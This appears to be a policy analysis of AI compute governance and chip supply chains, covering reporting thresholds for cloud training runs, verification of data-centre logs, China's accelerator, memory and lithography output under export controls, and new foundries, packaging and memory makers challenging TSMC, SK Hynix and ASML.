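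Customers can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting their work. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. A developer could have divided that into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each and placed them with several providers, none of which would have seen anything unusual. To detect this, the providers would have to pool their records, which is easier for five companies than for fifty. Pooling would also reveal each company's customers to its competitors, so a government agency would probably have to hold the data.

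About 29 per cent of compute is outside the five companies, and some of it is in China. A customer that one provider refuses can look for another in a country with looser rules, or buy chips and run them in its own building.

### When the cloud company is also the developer

Customer checks assume that the cloud company and its customer are different firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest AI developers use, whether they own or rent it. The third column of the table shows the top of each 90 per cent range divided by the bottom, so a larger number means a less certain estimate.

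| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Top of range ÷ bottom | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.7 | Outside cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.5 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 2.0 | Outside cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 2.7 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 1.3 | SpaceX |

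OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 48 per cent of the five developers' total compute. An outside company has billing records for that share, which a regulator could compare with the developer's own account. The rest was used by developers that belong to the same corporate group as the hardware's owner.

The two widest ranges are for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips their parent companies own but not how those companies divide them. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta also needs many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

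Meta's range is at least as wide as Google's, although Meta trains its largest models on other companies' chips. SpaceXAI, which also owns most of its hardware, has the narrowest range because its compute is mainly in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Outsiders therefore seem to lose more visibility when a company runs several large AI businesses on the same hardware than when it designs the chips. Separating Google's chip design from its cloud business would not reveal how much compute DeepMind uses.

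Designing the chips still matters to anyone who wants to verify the answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a log of what every chip does, and that verifiers check enough of the log to show that no large training run could be hiding in the rest. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and runs them for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If verifiers can account for 95 per cent, 3.6 million chip-hours remain. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so the unexplained hours could hold:

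3.6 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, so one month of unaccounted-for computing might fall short of that threshold. Two or three months' worth would exceed it, so verifiers would have to account for nearly all the computing.

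A verifier could check the log by repeating some of the work on hardware that both sides trust. If the developer uses Nvidia's chips, the verifier could buy the same chips from a reseller. To repeat work done on TPUs, it would need TPUs, which Google has sold only since July 2026, and it would rely on Google's hardware and software to check Google. To repeat work done on Microsoft's Maia, it would need Microsoft to supply the chips.

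Google is the only one of the five developers that trains its leading models on chips of its own design, in its own data centres. It is also one of the largest cloud companies, so under a customer-check system it would report on its customer Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind, while nobody outside Google would report on DeepMind. Microsoft and Amazon could end up in a similar position if their own model development grows, though Epoch AI does not know how large it is.

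A regulator can still get some information from outsiders. Electricity companies meter every data centre, and Epoch AI can estimate OpenAI's compute fairly closely mainly because OpenAI's power capacity is published. A rule that made every large developer publish the same figure would cost little, but it would not reveal how Google divides a building between DeepMind and its cloud customers. Google's employees know how it allocates its TPUs, and a regulator could learn this from them through interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend. Both measures have long precedents in other fields and need no new hardware.

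## Can China make accelerators without the shared suppliers?

The export rules that keep Nvidia's best chips from China also cut Chinese designers off from most of the suppliers that Google and Nvidia share. They face limits on orders from TSMC and Samsung, the three big HBM makers cannot sell Chinese chipmakers their latest memory, and ASML cannot sell EUV machines to Chinese foundries. China has plenty of chip designers, so its accelerator output shows how far a country can get when only the steps after design are limited.

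### Many designers, one main foundry

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. The table gives each chip's peak speed as a fraction of an H100's.

| Designer | Chip | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 0.8 | About 600,000 in 2025 |
| Huawei | Ascend 950 | 0.5 | About 1.1 million in 2026 (estimate) |
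| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | About 110,000 in 2025 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu 810E | About 0.15 | Not published |
| Baidu | M100 | Not published | Launch planned for 2026 |

Cambricon, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sold more than four times as many Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2025 as in 2024. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI, the company wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including a faster successor to the 590. Alibaba's chip roughly matches Nvidia's H20 but has less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware.

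ByteDance has mattered mostly as a customer, buying about 20,000 of Cambricon's chips in 2024, some 80 per cent of the total. If Samsung's pause in deliveries to ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit lasts, both will have to compete for capacity at SMIC, China's leading foundry, which already serves Huawei and Cambricon.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Neither the sales claim nor the forecast is strong evidence of the chips' quality, because Nvidia's best chips are barely available in China.

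The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, but that leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

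### Who may sell China the machines

Three governments control exports of the most important chipmaking tools. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for tools and services that go to Chinese factories making advanced chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year.

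The three lists do not match. Memory stacks and stacked chips need vertical channels etched through the silicon. Epoch AI finds that American rules cover Lam Research's machines for this step, while Tokyo Electron can still sell its own to China. Controlling only one of these competitors mostly shifts sales to the other. Chinese factories can also buy most of the equipment for grinding, cutting and bonding dies.

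The main pending change is the MATCH Act, the equipment bill before Congress. New limits would not remove the ASML machines that SMIC already runs, though those machines need spare parts and servicing. They would hurt most in lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found that Chinese firms now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is a weak test because KLA specialises in inspection.

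### Printing fine lines without EUV

A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k measures how well engineers control the process. With k at 0.28, an immersion machine (wavelength 193 nanometres, aperture 1.35) prints lines about 40 nanometres wide, and an EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, aperture 0.33) prints lines about 11 nanometres wide. The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips whose finest lines are roughly 15 to 20 nanometres wide.

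SMIC reaches those widths with multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this to overlaying several coarse stencils to make a detailed picture. In 2022 SMIC used multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre chips, which many experts had thought impossible with its equipment.

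Each extra exposure takes machine time, adds etching and deposition steps, and has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC. The delay also slows learning, because an engineer who changes a step at the start of the process gets three full results in two years instead of eight.

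The other cost is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, the yield would be only 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die, which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print.

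Huawei probably made the dies in its newest accelerator smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from Sophgo's order at TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that reduction raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent and the number of good dies per wafer from 14 to about 50. However, the smaller dies leave the 950 with less computing power than the 910C.

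SMIC's wafer supply does not limit Huawei in 2026. Making 1.1 million Ascend 950s, with two dies each and 50 good dies a wafer, would take about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by 2026. Even if SMIC's yield were a third of the figure assumed here, the Ascend 950 would use less than a fifth of that capacity. Tom's Hardware points out that phone chips and Cambricon's orders compete for the same lines, but there seems to be room for all of them.

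Chip quality is harder to improve. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead to 2030 and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process.

### Memory is the tightest limit

Before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's production that year will depend heavily on where its memory comes from.

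| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei gets around the shortage with the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. It reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer needs the 950DT's faster memory. DeepSeek wants 160,000 of the 950DTs, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60 per cent.

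Most of China's own HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that Nvidia's Blackwell uses. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said CXMT would start full production even though as few as 20 per cent of its chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

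Small errors compound when chips are stacked. If a stack has twelve layers and one bad layer ruins it, a factory that gets each layer right 97% of the time will produce 69% good stacks, while one that gets each layer right 90% of the time will produce 28%. The real process has more ways to fail, but the example shows that the gap in skill between CXMT and SK Hynix may be smaller than the gap in their yields, and that modest improvements would quickly raise CXMT's output.

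Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. At a yield of 25 per cent, 100,000 wafers would produce as much good memory as 36,000 at SK Hynix's yield. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others make more chips.

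### Packaging and stacked chips

China is much stronger in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, and Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have grown large doing it. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's low transistor density by putting more silicon in each package. It says the Ascend 970, due in 2028, will be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more of them.

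Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The method depends on hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly and allows far more connections than solder. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in storage chips. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint and uses 41 per cent less power. It does not plan a folded Ascend accelerator until 2030.

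The delay makes sense given the yields. When a factory bonds two whole wafers without first sorting the dies, a pair works only if both dies are good. About half the pairs would work for a phone chip with a 70 per cent yield, but only 1 or 2 per cent would for an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but that needs a different machine, which no export control covers either. Besi, the Dutch market leader for these machines, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

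### China's own lithography machines

China is closer to making its own immersion machines than many forecasters thought. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report in The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass production, with the first machines due at SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong in 2026. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day. A month before the report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

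That forecast could still be right, since James puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the next stage as limited commercial use.

But accelerators need so few wafers that even five machines might matter. If each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, five machines could process 75,000 wafers a year, more than the 43,000 that Huawei needs for its Ascend 950s. This assumes that the machines align repeated exposures accurately enough for 7-nanometre work, which nobody outside the programme has shown. The machines will probably start on easier layers, freeing ASML's machines for the difficult ones.

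EUV is much further away. According to CSIS, Huawei was reportedly pursuing two routes, one resembling ASML's method, in which a laser strikes droplets of tin to produce the light, and another that would draw a continuous beam from a ring of electrons. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with the laser method by 2026 and to reach volume production in 2027. By August 2026 China's prototype had made no chips, according to James.

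In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that produces 15 watts. The company says 90 per cent of the parts are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts. Printing speed is roughly proportional to power, so a machine that printed 200 wafers an hour with 500 watts would print about six with 15.

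The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. Less than 1 per cent of the light reaches the wafer, so the mirrors have to be very good. Jo (2026) is similarly sceptical of the Chinese announcements in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to help SMIC before 2030.

### Output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI's estimates are the most detailed public figures for Chinese output. The table adds two rough calculations. The total for China is scaled up from Huawei's output, assuming that Huawei makes 80 per cent of it. The figure for Nvidia's 2025 output is based on Jensen Huang's forecast of four to five million chips, four-fifths of them Blackwells, with each Blackwell counted as 2.5 H100s.

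| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, H100-equivalents | 530,000 (range 450,000 to 620,000) | 880,000 |
| All Chinese designers, H100-equivalents | About 660,000 | About 1.1 million |
| Nvidia, H100-equivalents | About 10 million | 23 million |
| China's output as a share of Nvidia's | About 7% | About 5% |

SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein estimated that Huawei would make 700,000 to 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but that range is probably too narrow. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, with an upper bound of 6 per cent.

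All these figures use peak speed, so they overstate the relative performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek's finding that a 910C achieves about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, not the 80 per cent its specifications imply.

Over 40 per cent of Huawei's 2026 computing power depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI therefore also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

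gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

On this model, the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's shrinks from nearly 200-fold in 2026 (about 73 × 2.7) to about 100-fold in 2028 (about 11 × 9). CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory gap, which is the first factor. The second factor grows because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than SMIC's process allows Huawei's to. Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

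The 1 per cent is a low estimate of what China can do unaided, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that need no HBM. If those chips are counted, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Even under more generous assumptions, Huawei would make far less computing power than Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers have 18 times the HBM capacity they had at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

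### Do the controls hold China back or push it on?

McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. In his most generous scenario, Huawei doubles production each year, but its output still falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. The Ascend 950 supports his case, since moving production to China made Huawei's chips slower. Epoch AI had earlier found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from tenfold in 2018 to threefold with the 910C. By a similar measure, the Ascend 950 is about five times slower than a Blackwell.

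The shortage is also visible in Huawei's behaviour. The company brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. Designing chips faster does little to help while Huawei lacks the memory they need.

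Critics of the controls can point to the Chinese DUV lithography machines now on their way to SMIC, which *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) describes as the possible start of a second supply chain. They can also point to Cambricon, whose revenue grew more than fivefold after the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Its average price rose by about a quarter, and it gained four new large customers. Cambricon struggled to find buyers while Nvidia's chips were available, but it now has more orders than it can easily fill, and the revenue is paying for its next design.

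A ban on finished chips gives Chinese designers customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while a ban on tools and memory limits how many chips those designers can make. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before these controls and set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. The controls have probably sped up the Chinese effort, especially among private buyers, but so far they have held back its output far more than they have helped it. The evidence for a rival supply chain is strongest in memory and immersion lithography and weakest in EUV.

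How much delay matters depends on how many chips China needs. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China only has to gather enough chips for one developer to keep up. If one company received all of Huawei's 2026 output, it would have more than the 620,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 and half as many as OpenAI used. CSIS expects this approach to fail by about 2030, when training one leading model may take millions of chips. McGuire points out that the computing power used in leading training runs has risen about fourfold a year since 2018, while Huawei's output grew by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026.

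China is also likely to hide its progress. CSIS thinks the United States might not learn of a major advance until one or two years after it happened. The immersion machines surprised forecasters, which is a reason to trust Epoch AI's estimates for 2030 less than those for 2026.

A supply chain far too small to rival Nvidia's could still defeat an inspection regime. A million H100-equivalents a year would fill ten data centres of the size that President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. If SMIC and CXMT made everything in those chips, TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would have no record of them. Epoch AI forecasts that China could be making chips at that rate by 2028, using only its own HBM. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that by the time hardware controls are developed and deployed, manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough to make them practical.

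## Will TSMC, the memory makers and ASML keep their positions?

Chinese firms have to copy tools and memory that others are barred from selling them. A company outside China can order ASML's machines and hire engineers who know how to run them, but it lacks practice, which costs billions and takes years to build up. Samsung and Intel are trying to win accelerator customers from TSMC, Japan is paying for a new foundry, and Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a factory for their own chips.

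| Project | Announced cost | Announcement to volume production | Share of its step now |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first advanced fab in Arizona | $12 billion at first | May 2020 to late 2024 | Part of TSMC's 85 to 95 per cent |
| Intel's new fabs in Arizona | $20 billion at first | March 2021 to late 2025 | Almost none for outside customers |
| Samsung in Taylor, Texas | $17 billion at first | November 2021 to 2027 (expected) | None yet |
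| Rapidus in Hokkaido | About ¥5 trillion ($32 billion) | August 2022 to 2027 (planned) | None |
| Terafab in Texas, first phase | $16.8 billion | August 2026 to 2028 (planned) | None |
| SK Hynix's M15X memory fab in Cheongju | 20 trillion won ($15 billion) | April 2024 to 2026 | Part of SK Hynix's 57 per cent |
| Micron's new memory fab in Idaho | $15 billion at first | September 2022 to 2027 (expected) | Part of Micron's fifth |

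SK Hynix took about two years because it was adding to a campus it already ran. Projects that started from an empty field or a new company have taken four and a half to six years, and most cost more than their owners first announced. A foundry announced today on a new site would probably not make chips in volume until 2031. If Terafab met its two-year target, it would be faster than every other logic plant in the table.

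### More countries, same foundry

TSMC is building more advanced capacity outside Taiwan than any of its challengers. Its planned investment in Arizona has reached $265 billion, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Chief executive C.C. Wei said in October 2026 that the company had also sent teams to look at Texas, because American customers keep asking for more capacity in the United States. TSMC has not named a site or an amount. Its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, and the one it is building in Dresden are for older kinds of chip.

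In 2025 TSMC expected Arizona to hold about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the sites were complete. The HHI of that capacity by country would then be 70² + 30² = 5,800, compared with 10,000 if all of it stayed in Taiwan. The HHI by company would not change. The American plants would help TSMC's customers if an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, but would not give them another supplier to bargain with.

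Eight Japanese firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022, and it is developing a 2-nanometre process with IBM. The Japanese government has planned to cover more than half the cost. Rapidus started a pilot line in 2025 and aims to begin volume production in 2027, but it has never made a commercial chip.

A new foundry could matter more than its size suggests, because accelerators need so few wafers. Consider one that processed 25,000 wafers a month, roughly the scale Rapidus has aimed for. If it got 30 good large dies from each wafer, perhaps half what TSMC would manage, it would make nine million dies a year. That is enough for 4.5 million accelerators with two dies each, about as many as Nvidia expected to ship in 2025. The difficulty is persuading a designer to commit a generation of chips to a factory with no track record.

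### Samsung and Intel

Samsung has the firmer orders. Tesla has signed up to have it make the AI5 and AI6 chips, and Anthropic is reportedly considering Samsung too. Neither company has an accelerator in volume production on Samsung's 2-nanometre lines yet.

Intel is further behind, but it made progress this autumn. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan announced the deal on 18 November without naming the customer. The customer will use 18A-P, a variant that entered risk production in June, which means Intel is making early wafers before it has fully proved the process. Intel has not disclosed the order volume.

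Tan also put the yield of 18A at 70 per cent, but he didn't explain which measure he meant, and that matters a good deal for accelerators. If 70 per cent of dies work at 115 square millimetres, about the size of a laptop processor's main die, then only 8 per cent would work at 800 square millimetres with the same defect rate. A designer could instead make four dies of 200 square millimetres, of which 54 per cent would work, and join the good ones in packaging. Designers can also switch off faulty parts of a large die, so the real yields would be higher. Intel's process therefore looks most useful to a designer who also uses its packaging.

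TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) reports a claim by the investment bank Piper Sandler that all eight are evaluating Intel's 14A, the process after 18A. TweakTown's *Intel's 18A-P process node is now in risk production* links Microsoft's next Maia chip to 18A-P and describes Tesla as signed up for 14A. An evaluation costs little and can help a designer negotiate with TSMC, so the eight evaluations are weak evidence of future orders.

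Intel's finances are the larger worry. Its foundry business lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40 per cent, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026). The foundry's revenue of $6.7 billion looks healthier than it is because it includes payments from Intel's own product divisions, as Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) points out. On the October earnings call, an analyst asked when outside revenue would be large enough to forecast. Tan gave no dates for customers on 18A or 14A, according to 华尔街见闻's *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026), and the company's shares fell nearly 30 per cent the next day.

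Part of that fall came from the memory shortage. Data centres are outbidding PC makers for memory, which makes PCs more expensive, and Intel expects PC unit sales to drop by about 12 per cent in 2026 and 10 per cent in 2027. PC processors are still Intel's largest business, and the company does not expect positive free cash flow in 2027. The memory chokepoint is therefore weakening the finances of the company with the best chance of easing the foundry chokepoint.

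Intel's expansion followed investments by the US government, SoftBank and Nvidia (Chen, 2026, *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*), and the company raised about $23 billion more around August, according to 华尔街见闻. At the third quarter's rate, the foundry would lose $7.6 billion a year, so the $23 billion alone would cover about three years of losses, but Intel also has fabs to equip.

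Outside customers would also have to compete with Intel's own products for fab capacity. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Tan says his priority is to make more of Intel's Xeon server processors.

### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX want to own the factory as well as design the chips, while most companies that integrate only do the design. Their project, Terafab, would make logic chips and memory and package them on one site in Grimes County, Texas. News.at's *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (2026) puts the full cost at up to $119 billion.

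SpaceX and Tesla justify Terafab's scale by their own demand, which they expect to exceed a terawatt of computing power a year, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). A terawatt would run about 670 million chips like Microsoft's Maia 200. If each chip has one large die and each wafer yields 60 good dies, making them would take about 11 million wafers a year. TSMC calls a site that processes 100,000 wafers a month a gigafab, and Terafab would need the capacity of about nine. The $16.8 billion planned for its first phase is less than the cost of one advanced fab.

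By late 2026 Terafab had a site and a director. *Tesla taps Intel 18A veteran to lead Terafab chip project in Texas* (Li, 2026) reports the appointment of Gary Jiang, who spent nearly 18 years in manufacturing at Intel. *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and has begun ordering tools from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips. But SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator describes only a general framework between the two companies, with projects, dates and spending still to negotiate.

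Terafab has also approached TSMC, reportedly offering funding, a shareholding and firm purchase commitments in return for new capacity, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026). Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and run Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it. On 15 October Wei confirmed the talks but, according to Zhang, insisted that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

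If Musk's plan succeeds, Terafab will be the first factory that an AI chip designer runs mainly for itself, and TSMC will lose a customer. The plant would still depend on Intel's manufacturing process and ASML's EUV machines. Wei wants Tesla and SpaceX to help pay for another TSMC fab instead.

### Packaging is loosening first

CoWoS places the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring beneath them. Intel's alternative, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. The bridges are embedded in the substrate, the board that carries the chips, only where two dies meet, so EMIB needs less silicon. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, and Intel designed it with future generations of HBM in mind.

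Two designers of custom accelerators have moved towards Intel's EMIB packaging. Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over TSMC's CoWoS-L for its ninth-generation TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, for chips of its own design in its Azure data centres. Neither Microsoft nor Intel said which chip would be first. Microsoft also designs general-purpose processors, so it may not be an accelerator.

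TrendForce's *Intel Eyes EMIB to Ramp up in 2H26* (2025) reported that Intel expected EMIB to ramp up in the second half of 2026, and already mentioned rumours of a TPU. The ninth-generation TPU has to follow the eighth, which is running late at MediaTek, so it seems unlikely to reach high volume before late 2027. That would be about two years after the first reports, much less time than a new logic process takes.

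The effect on concentration would be limited. Google used about an eighth of CoWoS capacity in 2025. If Intel had packaged all of those TPUs, TSMC's share of advanced packaging would have fallen from 90 to about 79 per cent and the HHI from 8,100 to about 6,300, equivalent to a market with 1.6 equal-sized firms instead of 1.2.

Both methods also need large, very flat substrates, which are in short supply. 华尔街见闻 reports that the shortage is holding back EMIB, with finished wafers waiting for packaging materials. A report copied to the industry forum SemiWiki describes customers paying Intel in advance for substrates. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all the insulating film inside them, so a designer who avoids TSMC's packaging lines still depends on a narrower market further up the supply chain.

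Samsung sells a similar technique, I-Cube, and has used it to package accelerators for smaller customers such as the South Korean start-up Rebellions. Amkor, an American packaging company, works with Intel on EMIB and is building a $7 billion plant in Arizona. It plans to start production there in 2028, more than four years after announcing the plant.

### Memory

The three HBM makers are adding capacity as fast as they can, but their expansion adds no new competitor. Samsung is catching up with SK Hynix. If the three had equal shares, the HHI would fall from 4,174 to 3,333, and it can't fall further without a fourth maker. The nearest candidate outside China is Saimemory, a SoftBank subsidiary that is developing a different kind of stacked memory with Intel and hopes to sell it around 2029.

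Micron's plants in Idaho and New York would reduce South Korean companies' share of the market, which is now nearly 80 per cent. The Idaho plant should produce its first wafers in 2027, and the New York one around 2030. Memory makers can expand HBM output sooner by converting lines that now make ordinary PC memory. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so converting lines worsens the PC memory shortage that is hurting Intel.

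Buyers could easily afford to sponsor a new memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers raised their spending on accelerator components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. They spent over $30 billion on HBM in 2025, twice the cost of SK Hynix's M15X fab. But customers have reportedly offered that kind of money instead to SK Hynix, the market leader. They need memory in 2027, and a new company could not deliver any until the 2030s.

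### Lithography

Every project in the table uses ASML's machines, including those meant to reduce dependence on TSMC, so more foundries and memory plants strengthen ASML's position. ASML finished 2025 with unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, or about 14 months of sales at that year's rate. Intel has also tied its 14A process to ASML's newest model, which costs over €300 million and has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. The larger aperture reduces the calculated width of the narrowest printable line from about 11 nanometres to 7.

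ASML is also improving its older EUV machines, which makes them harder for a challenger to overtake. In February 2026 it announced a 1,000-watt light source, up from about 600 watts, which should let one machine expose about 330 wafers an hour by 2030 instead of 220. Two machines would then do the work of three today.

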